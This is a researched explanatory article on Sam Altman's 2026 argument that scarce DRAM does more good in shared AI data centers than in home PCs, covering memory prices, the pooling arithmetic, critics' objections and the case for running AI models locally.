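# Sam Altman's argument that scarce computer memory is better used in AI data centers than in home PCs

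## The memory shortage and the interview

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In an interview on 29 October 2026, he argued that while computer memory is scarce, it is better used in shared data centers than in home PCs, where he said it sits idle about 95% of the time. He was answering people who think data centers will become unnecessary because they expect to run AI models on their own machines. PC owners and much of the technology press objected loudly. The price of a memory upgrade had more than quadrupled in a year. The disagreement is about how much home memory people really use, how much more AI work the same memory does when many users share it, how fully data centers use theirs, whether the memory in a PC could serve AI at all, and whether the fullest use of a scarce good is also its best use.

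### What the memory does

The scarce memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which the press coverage calls "RAM". It is a computer's working memory and holds the data the processor works on, including the operating system, every open program and the documents or browser tabs inside them. Each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it, so the contents vanish when the power goes off. Files are stored on a separate drive, usually built from a slower kind of chip called NAND flash. A PC with too little DRAM has to keep moving data between memory and the drive, which slows it down badly. An ordinary home PC has 16 or 32 gigabytes of DRAM.

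An AI model can need far more memory. It consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training, and a computer must hold them in memory while it runs the model to answer requests, which is called inference. The memory needed is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. A model with 70 billion weights, at the common two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces that to 35 gigabytes but somewhat reduces the quality of the model's answers. Enthusiasts use this rounding to fit open-weight models (Altman and the press say "open source"), whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Running a model this way is called local inference.

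A language model needs memory for its KV cache as well as its weights. The model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each new token depends on the conversation so far. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, the software stores two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every earlier token at every layer of the model. For a model with 80 layers and 1,024 numbers in each list, at two bytes a number, the cache takes up 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 33 gigabytes. Each conversation needs its own cache, although many users can share one copy of the weights.

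### One supply of wafers

Desktop PCs and ordinary servers use DDR5, which comes on sticks that slot into the motherboard. Phones, thin laptops and some AI servers use LPDDR5X, a low-power version that manufacturers usually solder in place. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM chips right beside an AI processor. The two have so many connections that a single modern stack can deliver more than a terabyte of data a second, about ten times as much as two sticks of DDR5 in a desktop PC. HBM is also expensive. The market researcher TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte) in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

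The same few companies make all of these products from the same silicon wafers. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of the world's advanced memory, as Rojas (2026) notes in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*. Their factories can process only so many wafers a month, and new ones take years to build, so a wafer used for HBM or server modules can't be used for PC memory.

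### The shortage

Data centers are the main source of the squeeze. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that the big cloud companies' capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. DRAM and flash together would take 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, partly because the companies want more memory and partly because each gigabyte costs them more. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) described how their demand spread beyond HBM. As AI work expanded from training models to inference, cloud companies also began ordering general-purpose servers and the ordinary server modules, of many sizes, that go in them. That brought them into more direct competition with PC makers.

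Large buyers negotiate prices with the memory makers every quarter, and these contract prices rose sharply in late 2025. On 29 October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices, meaning all DRAM except HBM, from 8–13% to 18–23%. The firm already expected DDR5 to become more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, the current HBM generation at the time. In February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) put the first-quarter rise at 90–95%, with PC memory prices at least doubling. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 58–63% in the second quarter, as makers moved capacity toward HBM and servers.

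Memory prices rose more slowly in the summer, when PC and phone makers began to reach the limit of what they could afford. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected a rise of 10–15% for the fourth.

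Multiplied together through the third quarter of 2026, these forecasts put contract prices at 4.0 to 4.6 times their level a year earlier. *Memory price skyrockets*, a TechRadar article, gives estimates for the same quarter from Counterpoint, another research firm. DRAM revenue rose 369% from a year earlier, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew only about 4%. Those estimates imply an average price about 4.5 times as high, which is within the forecast range.

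Retail memory prices have also risen sharply. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found from retail listings that the average 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose 363% in price between September 2025 and September 2026, while a fast 64-gigabyte kit went from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400. By November, the cheapest fast 32-gigabyte kit from Amazon or a manufacturer cost about $485, up from $395 in September, according to BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026). *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gives a US average of about $675 for a 32-gigabyte kit at the end of November. That is about $21 a gigabyte, not far below the bottom of TrendForce's price range for HBM4.

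In the most recent monthly figures, the price of ordinary PC DRAM rose for an eighth month in a row and set another record, but weak PC sales slowed the increase, the South Korean business daily Edaily reported on 1 December in *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026).

The cost has worked its way into finished devices and into how many of them people buy.

- Laptops: TrendForce figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026) have notebook shipments falling 14% in the third quarter of 2026 and another 9% in the fourth. That would leave them about 22% below their level in the spring. PC brands have also started fitting smaller drives in mainstream models to save money, according to Evertiq.
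- Phones: the research firm IDC, which Burke and colleagues quote, expects the average smartphone to sell for $581 in 2026, up 27.6% in a year, and shipments to fall by 16.7%.
- Consoles: these have become more expensive too, as White (2026) writes in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its "terrible…"*, a report for the gaming site FRVR that gives no figures.

Unlike households, big cloud companies have some protection from rising memory prices. Several in the United States have signed multi-year agreements that limit how far suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

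Micron has left the consumer market. In December 2025 it announced that it would wind down Crucial, the brand under which it sold memory and drives directly to PC owners. According to White, the company justified its priorities by calling memory for AI data centers "essential". Micron still makes DRAM that other firms build into PCs.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply Stargate, its data-center program, with up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or as much as 40% of world output. White writes that OpenAI is "allowed" to buy that share, which makes the arrangement sound firmer than it was. The chipmakers signed letters of intent, which ordinarily set out a plan without obliging anyone to buy or deliver, and the 900,000 wafers were a ceiling. The figure reflects OpenAI's ambitions in late 2025 rather than the amount of memory it owns.

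### When it might end

Few in the industry expect the shortage to ease soon. Micron has said that substantial shortages will last into 2027, and PC buyers may be hit harder than others. Evertiq reports TrendForce's warning that the supply of PC DRAM could shrink in 2027 as more capacity moves to servers. PC makers are already buying heavily in anticipation.

The forecasters disagree mainly about when prices will stop rising. At a presentation in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce predicted increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. Compounded, those increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027. TrendForce doesn't expect them to fall until 2028, according to Pritchard.

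A forecast in Edaily's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) is close to TrendForce's view, although its figure looks much more dramatic. It puts Samsung's and SK Hynix's average DRAM price 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026. Because prices climbed all through 2026, the year's average is well below the price at the end of the year, and the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly forecasts imply a 2027 average about 45% higher than 2026's. The Edaily forecast also dismissed worries about November's drop in spot prices, the prices at which traders sell smaller lots outside the quarterly contracts. If prices level off as these firms describe, a PC buyer would still pay several times the 2025 price for memory.

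### The episode in dates

- 29 October 2026: John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, releases his conversation with Altman on his interview series, as Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. The part on computing power begins 25 minutes in. Altman calls it "quite terrible", from a global point of view, for everyone to keep scarce DRAM in a computer of their own.
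- 30 October: press reports of the remark begin to appear, White's among them, and gamers and PC builders react angrily. A day later Engadget carries Moon's *Sam Altman Is Upset At You For Hoarding RAM* (2026).
- 3 November: Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI business, joins in the mockery, as Moore (2026) reports in *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!'*.
- 4 November: Altman replies on X that people have misunderstood him and changes his name there to "Ram Altman". Amprazis (2026), in *Τρέχει να τα μαζέψει ο Altman*, had the story by 10:46 UTC, when it was still before three in the morning in California, so some of the posts may date from the evening of 3 November local time.
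- 5 November: TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals* presents the posts as a retreat. At some point in these weeks an engineer releases a tool that emails Altman about the unused RAM in the sender's PC.
- 17 November: Altman returns to the subject in a talk with the news outlet Semafor, which is the occasion for GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy…"*. He repeats that people misinterpreted him, and stands by part of what he said.

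## Altman's case for pooling memory in data centers

### What he said

Altman makes the remark about 29 minutes into the video, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*. That is about four minutes into the section Cheeky Pint labels "Compute".

White gives the fullest version of the passage. Altman said that "from a global allocation perspective" it is "quite terrible" for everyone to have "a bunch of the world's limited supply of DRAM" in their own computer, and for it to "be used 5% of the time". With supply so tight, he said, "you want maximum utilization in the cloud". He said that many people's intuition is the opposite. "A lot of people want local inference", he said, and they assume that it solves the problem because people will run open-source models on their own computers and "we're not going to need all the stuff" in the data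 center.

The outlets quote Altman slightly differently. White has "everyone" where TechRadar has "everybody", and White's "very constrained environment" is a "very supply constrained environment" in TechRadar and in EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026). These differences don't affect the meaning, but two editorial changes do. TechRadar replaced the words about 5% with an ellipsis, so its quotation gives Altman's verdict on home memory without the reason he gave. White inserted "DRAM" in brackets after "all the stuff", which turns a sentence about data centers in general into one about memory.

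The surrounding discussion also dealt with scarcity, including memory makers' caution about expanding and Jalapeno, an AI processor that OpenAI is designing with AI's help. Because the world will be short of silicon capacity, Altman said, "we all have a shared interest". White ends the quotation there but then reports Altman's hope that AI could create something as important as the transistor or discover major gains in efficiency. The shared interest therefore seems to be in using today's silicon for AI that may make future silicon go further. This is the closest Altman came to explaining why AI should have a strong claim on a scarce material.

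### The argument in steps

Altman made his case in a few sentences over a beer and left out some steps. With those steps added, the argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. The supply of DRAM is fixed for now. Altman stated this, in the phrases about a limited supply and a constrained environment.
2. Memory in home computers is idle most of the time. He stated this too, and put a number on it. As EconoTimes pointed out, he didn't explain how he had measured the 5%.
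3. Memory in shared data centers is busy much more of the time. He only implied this, by naming maximum utilization in the cloud as the goal. The argument needs it to be true of the data centers that exist.
4. Memory bound for home PCs could serve AI in a data center instead. He didn't say so, but if it couldn't, keeping it out of homes would gain nothing.
5. Memory that is busy for more hours produces more value. This is also unstated. Altman counted hours of use and said nothing about what an hour is worth in each place.
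6. Nothing else about having memory at home outweighs the gain. He left this out in October and came back to it in November.

Conclusion: while the shortage lasts, scarce memory should go to data centers rather than to home PCs.

One person's idle memory matters to others only because memory is scarce. Manufacturers can ordinarily make another memory kit for the next buyer, but when their factories are already running at their limit, no one else can have the memory in a home PC. The conclusion therefore no longer holds once supply catches up. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said in November that he had predicted a serious memory bottleneck some years earlier, and that prices had since risen five- or even sevenfold. That is more than the roughly fourfold rise in contract prices over the past year, although he may have been counting from an earlier date.

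The good a gigabyte of memory does, whether at home or in a data center, is the share of the time it is in use multiplied by the value of an hour's use. If home memory is in use for a share *h* of the time and data center memory for a share *s*, the gigabyte does more good in the data center unless an hour of use at home is worth more than *s*/*h* times as much as an hour of use in the data center.

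With Altman's figure of 5% use at home and a data center that is always busy, that ratio is 20. An hour of gaming or video editing would have to be worth more than twenty hours of AI work on the same gigabyte for the memory to be better used at home. If the data center were busy only half the time, the ratio would still be 10, so his argument doesn't need data centers to be anywhere near full. But it is just as sensitive to the figure for homes, and plausible estimates of that figure vary widely. If home memory were in use 40% of the time and data-center memory 60%, the ratio would be only 1.5, and the argument would depend almost entirely on which use people value more.

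### Why sharing saves memory

The idea behind "maximum utilization" is much older than AI. It works for anything that people need occasionally and at different times.

Suppose ten people each need a powerful machine for one hour in twenty, which is Altman's 5%. If each buys one, the machines sit idle 95% of the time. Together they need only ten hours of machine time in every twenty, so they could share one machine if they agreed on a timetable. That machine would be busy half the time, and the other nine would be free for other people.

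Most people would rather not book in advance. If the ten turn up at random, nobody needs a machine in 60% of the hours, one person does in 32%, two people do in 7%, and three or more do in only about 1%. Two machines are therefore enough in about 99% of the hours. A group that shares needs far less capacity than ten separate owners would, because each owner must have enough for their own peak and their busy hours rarely coincide.

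The effect grows with the size of the group, because random ups and downs in use matter less when more people share the machines. The table shows how many machines a group needs to have enough for everyone 99.9% of the time, again assuming that each person uses one 5% of the time.

| People sharing | Machines needed | Time each machine is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 17% |
| 100 | 13 | 38% |
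| 1,000 | about 73 | 68% |
| 10,000 | about 570 | 88% |

A pool serving ten thousand people needs about one machine for every eighteen of them. The machines are still idle 12% of the time, because the pool needs spare capacity to serve people without a wait. Altman later described the ideal as keeping memory busy 100% of the time, but that would mean making some users queue.

This calculation assumes that people's busy hours are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a thousand people do all their computing in the same five hours of the evening. They need about 280 machines rather than 73, and each machine is busy only 18% of the time. That is still more than three times the 5% figure, but most of the gain is lost. If all thousand wanted the same hour, sharing wouldn't reduce the number of machines at all. A data center with customers on several continents can even out the peaks, and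 it can fill the quiet hours with work that nobody is waiting for. AI servers can also gain from batching, in which one copy of a model's weights serves many users at once. The example leaves out batching because it gives each user a whole machine.

### What he wanted done with the memory

Much of the press took Altman to be complaining about memory that people already own. Moon's headline described him as upset at readers for "hoarding" it. White wrote that he regards the 32 gigabytes in an ordinary computer as "tantamount to public greed". Tom's Hardware also made the 32 gigabytes seem to be the problem, although it reported that the subject was local inference. Altman's words allow that reading. Memory "sitting in their own computer" sounds like memory that is already there, and he said "everyone", which includes people with no interest in running AI at home. But he didn't propose a way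 to get memory out of PCs or ask anyone to give theirs up.

He might instead have meant that manufacturers should send more of their future output to data centers and less to PCs. This would be a more practical demand, since the makers decide every month how to use their wafers. The phrase "global allocation" and the talk of limited silicon both fit this reading, and OpenAI has a large stake in how that output is divided through its letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix. Soon after the interview, Altman courted both groups in person. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported on 6 November that he met about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of its chip business, and had lunch with Chey, the head of SK. Samsung called the visit an executive AI seminar, and neither company announced a new memory deal. Samsung had already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027.

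However, Altman reportedly made a somewhat different request of Samsung's leaders. He urged them to invest more, while warning that demand for AI memory could swing in the short term, according to 박 and 임 (2026), in *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼…*, an exclusive in South Korea's *Financial News*. More investment would increase the total supply of memory without necessarily taking wafers away from PCs, although OpenAI wants so much memory that it would presumably expect a good part of the new output.

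Judging by the opening of the passage, Altman seems to be talking only about the extra memory that people would need to run AI at home. For home computers to replace data centers, a great many people would each need enough memory for a whole model, on top of what their other programs use. If ten people each run a 35-gigabyte model at home, their computers hold 350 gigabytes of weights in total, compared with 70 gigabytes for two shared machines serving the same ten people. Each conversation needs its own KV cache in either case.

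The 5% figure also makes more sense on this reading. Five percent of a day is 72 minutes, a believable amount of time for someone to spend with an AI model. Altman's wording fits too. He said it is terrible "to have everyone have" the memory, which can describe a proposed situation as easily as the current one.

The context best supports this last interpretation. Altman was disputing a forecast about what the world will need, not telling individuals what to buy. Still, his argument implies a view about production. If most AI work is to stay in data centers, the memory for it has to go there, and during a shortage that leaves less for PCs. The people who reacted angrily had therefore noticed a real implication, even if many of them wrongly applied it to the memory already in their computers.

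EconoTimes interpreted Altman in yet another way, as urging cloud operators to use their existing memory more fully. His sentence about maximum utilization could mean that on its own, but in the sentence before it he contrasts the cloud with home computers, and an appeal to cloud operators wouldn't be a reply to people who think they can do without the cloud.

### What he said in November

Altman first clarified his comments in posts on X on 4 November. According to GamesRadar+, he wrote that he does "want the world to have tons of memory" and wants people to put as much of it as they like in their computers. He also complained that people had taken his words out of context. TechRadar wasn't persuaded, and asked whether he was clarifying his comments or trying to save face.

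His complaint is partly fair. Several headlines left out that he was talking about local inference, which made the remark sound like an attack on anyone with a gaming PC. But the omission affects whom he seems to be criticizing more than what he said. The outlets accurately reported his sentence, in which he called it terrible for everyone to have scarce memory at home.

Altman gave a fuller answer on 16 November at Silicon Valley & the World, a Semafor event (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI Growth*). Bentley (2026), in *Sam Altman says he reckons people should have RAM, actually*, quoted his new position in the headline, "I want to be clear, I want people to have a lot of RAM". In the longest published extract, from GamesRadar+, Altman said that everybody should "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer" and that "the home tinkering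 is great". He said people had misinterpreted his original comment, but "there is a true part of it".

He then restated the true part, saying that if the shortage is going to continue, "the optimal thing would be" for people to share memory so that it is "working 100% of the time", instead of leaving it "sometimes off" in an "edge device", meaning a user's own computer or phone. He qualified this by saying it was optimal "whether or not we'll decide to do it" and that there are "other tradeoffs", such as people being able to run AI models at home. He added that optimal use of the limited supply "maybe is not the reason to make the decision".

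These statements show that Altman doesn't want people to give up the memory they have. He also withdraws his earlier scolding. In October he presented home AI as a misallocation, but in November he treated it as something valuable that the world might reasonably choose to pay for. He thereby concedes that other considerations may outweigh fuller use of memory, so showing that data centers would use it more fully is no longer enough to establish that it should go there.

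Altman repeated the comparison between homes and data centers, but with more confidence about data centers. He went from "maximum utilization" to 100% for data centers, while in the extract he describes home memory as "sometimes off". Nobody would dispute that, and it is a much weaker claim than 5% use. He neither withdrew nor defended the 5% figure.

The clarifications also don't settle who should get the next wafer. A person can want both households and data centers to have all the memory they want, but the two compete for it while supply is fixed. Only more production would satisfy both. Altman has asked Samsung to produce more, but Duprey reports that he also warned at the Semafor event that many hardware suppliers are planning around the same few buyers. A memory maker deciding whether to pay for a new factory could take that warning as a reason to wait.

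## The critics' case for memory in people's own computers

PC owners reacted badly to Altman's remark, as Nield (2026) reported in *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'*. Nield fairly summarized the remark in one line: individual PCs rarely make full use of their RAM. Much of the response was ridicule, but critics also raised serious objections. They disputed the 5% figure and the assumptions around it, blamed AI companies for the shortage, and pointed out what OpenAI stood to gain. Before the interview, advocates of local AI had argued that people should own the machine that runs their AI, for reasons that have little to do with how heavily it is used.

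### The 5% figure

Duncan Robertson called Altman's claim "dangerously inaccurate" in GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5% of the time* (2026). He took Altman to mean that people who install memory in their PCs use it only 5% of the time. Robertson joked that Altman wouldn't have been very successful at building gaming PCs if he had put RAM in only 5% of them. People can also need all of their memory even if they seldom use it. Someone who plays a game that needs 16 gigabytes has to own all 16, even if they play for only an hour a day.

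Robertson then softened the charge, saying he was sure that Altman didn't mean active gamers and thought he more likely meant inactive or old computers whose memory data centers could use. This generous reading doesn't fit the context, because Altman was talking about people who expect to run AI at home. Whether someone games on a PC every day or keeps an old one in a cupboard doesn't show how often they would run AI at home.

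Kicevski (2026), in *Sam Altman Says PC Owners Should Have Plenty of RAM*, describes the price rise Altman gave in November as a guess and reports that Altman said he didn't know the exact figure.

A higher figure would weaken Altman's argument but not necessarily defeat it. Someone who plays for three hours every day keeps a PC busy 12.5% of the time. By Altman's way of counting, an hour of play would then have to be worth more than eight hours of AI work on the same memory if the data center is always busy, or more than four if it is busy half the time. Those thresholds are much easier to meet than twenty hours, but they still favor the data center unless people value an hour of their own use several times as highly as an hour of AI work. Only measurements of home PCs can show which figure is realistic.

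### What Altman takes for granted

Andrew Freedman, who covered the interview for Tom's Hardware, objected to two of Altman's assumptions. The first is that data center construction won't slow down. The second is that AI running around the clock is worth more than what people do with memory at home, such as spreadsheets, browsing, games and occasional local AI.

The pace of construction matters because memory makers can't turn HBM back into memory sticks for PCs. If demand for AI falls short of the forecasts, households will have gone without memory for servers that sit partly idle. Altman's warnings, to Samsung and at the Semafor event, partly support this worry, although TrendForce's spending forecast for 2027 shows little sign of a slowdown yet.

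Freedman's list of home uses also suggests that only part of a household's memory is in dispute. Someone who does all their AI work in ChatGPT still needs memory for their browser and spreadsheets. Data centers can run the local AI on the list, and streaming services can run some of the games, but a household can't give up most of its memory and carry on as before. Counting the hours that memory is busy also doesn't settle whether an hour of AI is worth more than an hour of gaming.

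### Who caused the shortage

Some critics thought Altman was the wrong person to complain. In *You don't hate him enough*, a furious article for Windows Central, Corden (2026) blames the scarcity on Altman and other AI executives and accuses Altman of wanting to deprive people of ownership. Corden includes a social-media post by someone who uses a lawn mower once a week and asks whether to rent one from OpenAI instead.

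The lawn mower is a good comparison up to a point. People own many things they rarely use, because they want them at hand, and nobody objects. But unlike an idle mower, idle memory leaves less for other people during a shortage. The post then turns to who caused the DRAM shortage, apparently in anticipation of this reply.

The critics are largely right on that question, although OpenAI is only one of several large buyers. Responsibility for the shortage doesn't determine where the next gigabyte will do the most good, but it does affect how fair the arrangement is, because PC buyers are paying several times the old price for a shortage they did little to create. The supply of memory is fixed for now, but a few companies, including Altman's own, decide how much to order for data centers. Altman left this out and treated the shortage as a fact of life to which everyone must adapt.

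### OpenAI's interest in the answer

Freedman and the technology site Gizmodo both accused Altman of defending his own business. OpenAI sells access to closed models on its servers, and a customer who can run a good enough open-weight model at home may stop paying. Corden recalled Altman's earlier hope of selling computing "on a meter", like water or electricity. Memory would also be cheaper for OpenAI if PC makers competed less for the same wafers.

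These are good reasons to check what Altman said, but they don't make it false. Anyone can work out that a thousand occasional users need far fewer machines if they share them. His interests matter more where outsiders have to take his word, as with how fully OpenAI uses the memory it already has. Altman is better placed than any of his critics to know that, and he gave no figure.

People with no obvious stake in OpenAI's sales had made much the same argument before Altman. In May 2026, *Local AI needs to be the norm*, an essay by the developer Cyrus Lopez, drew about 700 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter, barrkel, replied that local models are "extraordinarily expensive if you're not maximizing throughput", which home users won't be. The model has to stay in costly memory with a fast connection to the processor, whether or not anyone is using it. Barrkel added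 that software developers can't know which model a customer has installed or what it can do.

DoctorOetker, another commenter in cylo's thread, agreed that shared servers have an advantage but thought it came mainly from batching, which helps less in long conversations with large KV caches. How much less is an engineering question that doesn't depend on Altman's motives.

Elon Musk, one of Altman's critics, said that "the people deserve to have their RAM too," as Moore reported, but he also has a stake in AI data centers through xAI. The AI researcher Raffel (2025) notes in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step towards a less dystopian future* that xAI rents out capacity at its Colossus site to Anthropic.

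### OpenAI's own models for home computers

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a license that lets anyone use and modify them. That doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, that the company wants nobody to run AI at home. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the smaller model as ideal for "local inference" and for work "without costly infrastructure", on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger one needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. The independent developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, expected the smaller model to run quite comfortably on a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware later wrote that Altman seemed to see 32 gigabytes of memory in a desktop PC as the problem.

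Altman could answer that his argument applies only during a shortage, and OpenAI released these models before memory prices began their steep rise. Other evidence also suggests that he isn't opposed to local AI in principle. In a joint interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he said that OpenAI would someday make an "incredible consumer device" that could run a model locally, a remark Siegler notes in *OpenAI's Local AI Device Dreams*. If OpenAI hopes to sell such a device, it will want some memory to go to consumer devices.

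But OpenAI has given away only models that pose little threat to its best products. By its own account, the two gpt-oss models performed about as well as o3-mini and o4-mini, small models in its paid range. The launches OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no open-weight model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, to show the speed of the company's new data-center chip. There may be a newer American open-weight release, because the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions that "a major US lab returned to open weights" over the summer, without naming the lab.

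The record is therefore consistent with a milder version of the critics' charge. OpenAI is willing to let people run modest models at home while it rents out the best ones, and Altman's argument about memory suits that business well.

### Privacy, independence and the freedom to modify

The people who argue for local AI at length mostly don't dispute that shared machines are busier. Lopez (2025), in *Local AI Needs to be the Norm*, the essay that cylo posted, agrees with Altman that hardware in people's hands is mostly idle, but concludes that it should be put to work where it is. He complains that the AI processor in a phone sits unused while the phone waits for an answer from "a server farm in Virginia". This is a sound reply as long as the model fits in memory that the owner needs anyway, but it doesn't justify buying more memory.

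Lopez gives the example of his own news app, which summarizes articles with a model that Apple builds into its devices. The app splits a long article into pieces of about 10,000 characters, has the model take notes on each, and combines the notes into a summary. The article never has to leave the phone. If the app sent users' text to an AI company instead, Lopez would have to worry about how long the company kept it, whether it trained models on it, and what would happen after a security breach or a government request. His app would also stop working whenever the server failed or a bill went unpaid.

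The privacy worry has a precedent. In mid-2025, Willison reported with alarm that a court hearing the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI had ordered the company to save all ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected to the order. A company that sincerely promises to delete a conversation may later be legally required to keep it, but a conversation that stays on the user's computer never reaches the company's logs. This matters especially to people such as doctors and journalists, who may have no right to pass on what others have told them.

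A model on the user's own device can also work without an internet connection, and many people don't have a dependable one. In 2024, 83% of people in cities used the internet but only 48% of people in rural areas did, according to the UN Development Programme's *Why the future of AI is also local*. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to fit on the phone.

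In the essay *keep your models close*, V Buckenham thinks of an AI model as a compressed copy of a large part of human culture, and objects to companies charging rent for access to something that everyone helped to make. Buckenham would like to add a feature for cutting people and objects out of photos to an app called Downpour, but won't do it if every use costs money. Running the model on the user's phone would remove that cost. For transcribing speech, Buckenham already uses a program built on Whisper, another model that OpenAI has made available to download, and likes that it can't go bust or change its business model.

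Users of hosted models have no such security. Raffel points out that AI companies frequently retire versions that people rely on. Governments can also intervene. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 public in July 2026 only after a review by the Trump administration, the first such review of a leading American model. Mozilla reports that Washington also considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A ban on new releases wouldn't erase the copies that people already have.

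Owners can also change a model they have downloaded. Raffel imagines a "Colin model" that would write in his voice and know his tastes. An employer could use it only by working with him. He hopes such models would make people more valuable at work instead of replacing them. Mozilla's example is a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market. The license it uses keeps the recordings with the communities that made them.

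Some of these benefits don't require memory at home. Buckenham notes that anyone offering a service based on an open-weight model can choose which company hosts it, and so isn't tied to one expensive provider. People can also modify such a model on a rented server, and take their copy elsewhere if the hosting company closes. Altman could therefore accept much of the case for open models and still want the memory in data centers. The best reasons for having the memory in one's own machine are privacy from the hosting company and use without a connection, which are harder to get when the model runs in a data center. Owning the memory also removes the charge for each use, though at current prices the buyer pays a lot for it upfront.

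### What people can do with a local model

Lopez admits that local models are less intelligent than hosted ones. But he argues that most apps need a model only to summarize, sort, extract or rewrite text the user already has, and that small models do this well. He would keep cloud models for the jobs that need them.

Others doubted that local models were worth spending much money on. In *Local LLMs are how nerds now justify a big computer they don't need*, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (2025) wrote that local models were all "vastly behind the frontier models available for rent" and for most developers "a curiosity at best". He conceded that this might change. Seven months later the engineer Vicki Boykis, who had worked with local models since they came out, wrote in her newsletter, Normcore Tech, that they were "surprisingly good now". She was using a 2022 Mac with 64 gigabytes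 of memory, twice as much as an ordinary well-equipped PC.

Raffel compares two specific models in an essay that is dated 2025 but cites work from April 2026. He writes that the open-weight model Qwen3.6 35B-A3B runs at useful speeds on a MacBook Pro and scores about as well on a widely used index of AI ability as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model that many people considered highly capable. At half a byte each, Qwen's 35 billion weights take up about 17.5 gigabytes before any KV cache, which is more than half the memory of a 32-gigabyte PC. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are a little over four months behind the best closed ones, but that estimate doesn't measure the lag for home users, because some open models need a server.

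Running a model at home is also still a chore. Users have to work out which models fit their hardware, how far to round the weights and which program to use, as Raffel admits. He is more concerned about misuse. No company monitors how a downloaded model is used, and users can retrain it to ignore its safety training, which might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Raffel doesn't think this justifies keeping all models closed. He wants researchers to make the retraining so expensive that it isn't worthwhile for an attacker.

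If local models improved, more people would want enough memory to run them, which would make the shortage worse, as Altman fears. But people would also use them for more of the day, so the 5% figure would become less and less accurate. Owning the memory makes most sense for the heaviest users. Someone who runs a model on private documents all night has a far better claim to 64 gigabytes than someone who asks a chatbot two questions a day.

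## How much home memory is used

Altman gave no source for the 5% figure, and it isn't clear what he was counting. HardverFokusz.hu wrote in the summary of its report on the interview that PC owners use only 5% of their memory's capacity, but in the article itself it wrote that they use the memory 5% of the time. Altman's own words were about time, but he could have meant time at the PC or time running an AI model. The figure for the same PC can be 5% by one of these measures and 20% by the other.

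### Three ways to count

Five percent of a day is 1.2 hours. The figure could refer to a share of any of these:

- Hours of use: the part of the day when someone is using the PC.
- Gigabyte-hours: one gigabyte-hour is one gigabyte of memory held for one hour, so a PC with 32 gigabytes has 768 of them a day. The share in use is the part that programs fill while someone is using the PC.
- Model hours: the part of the day when the PC is running an AI model.

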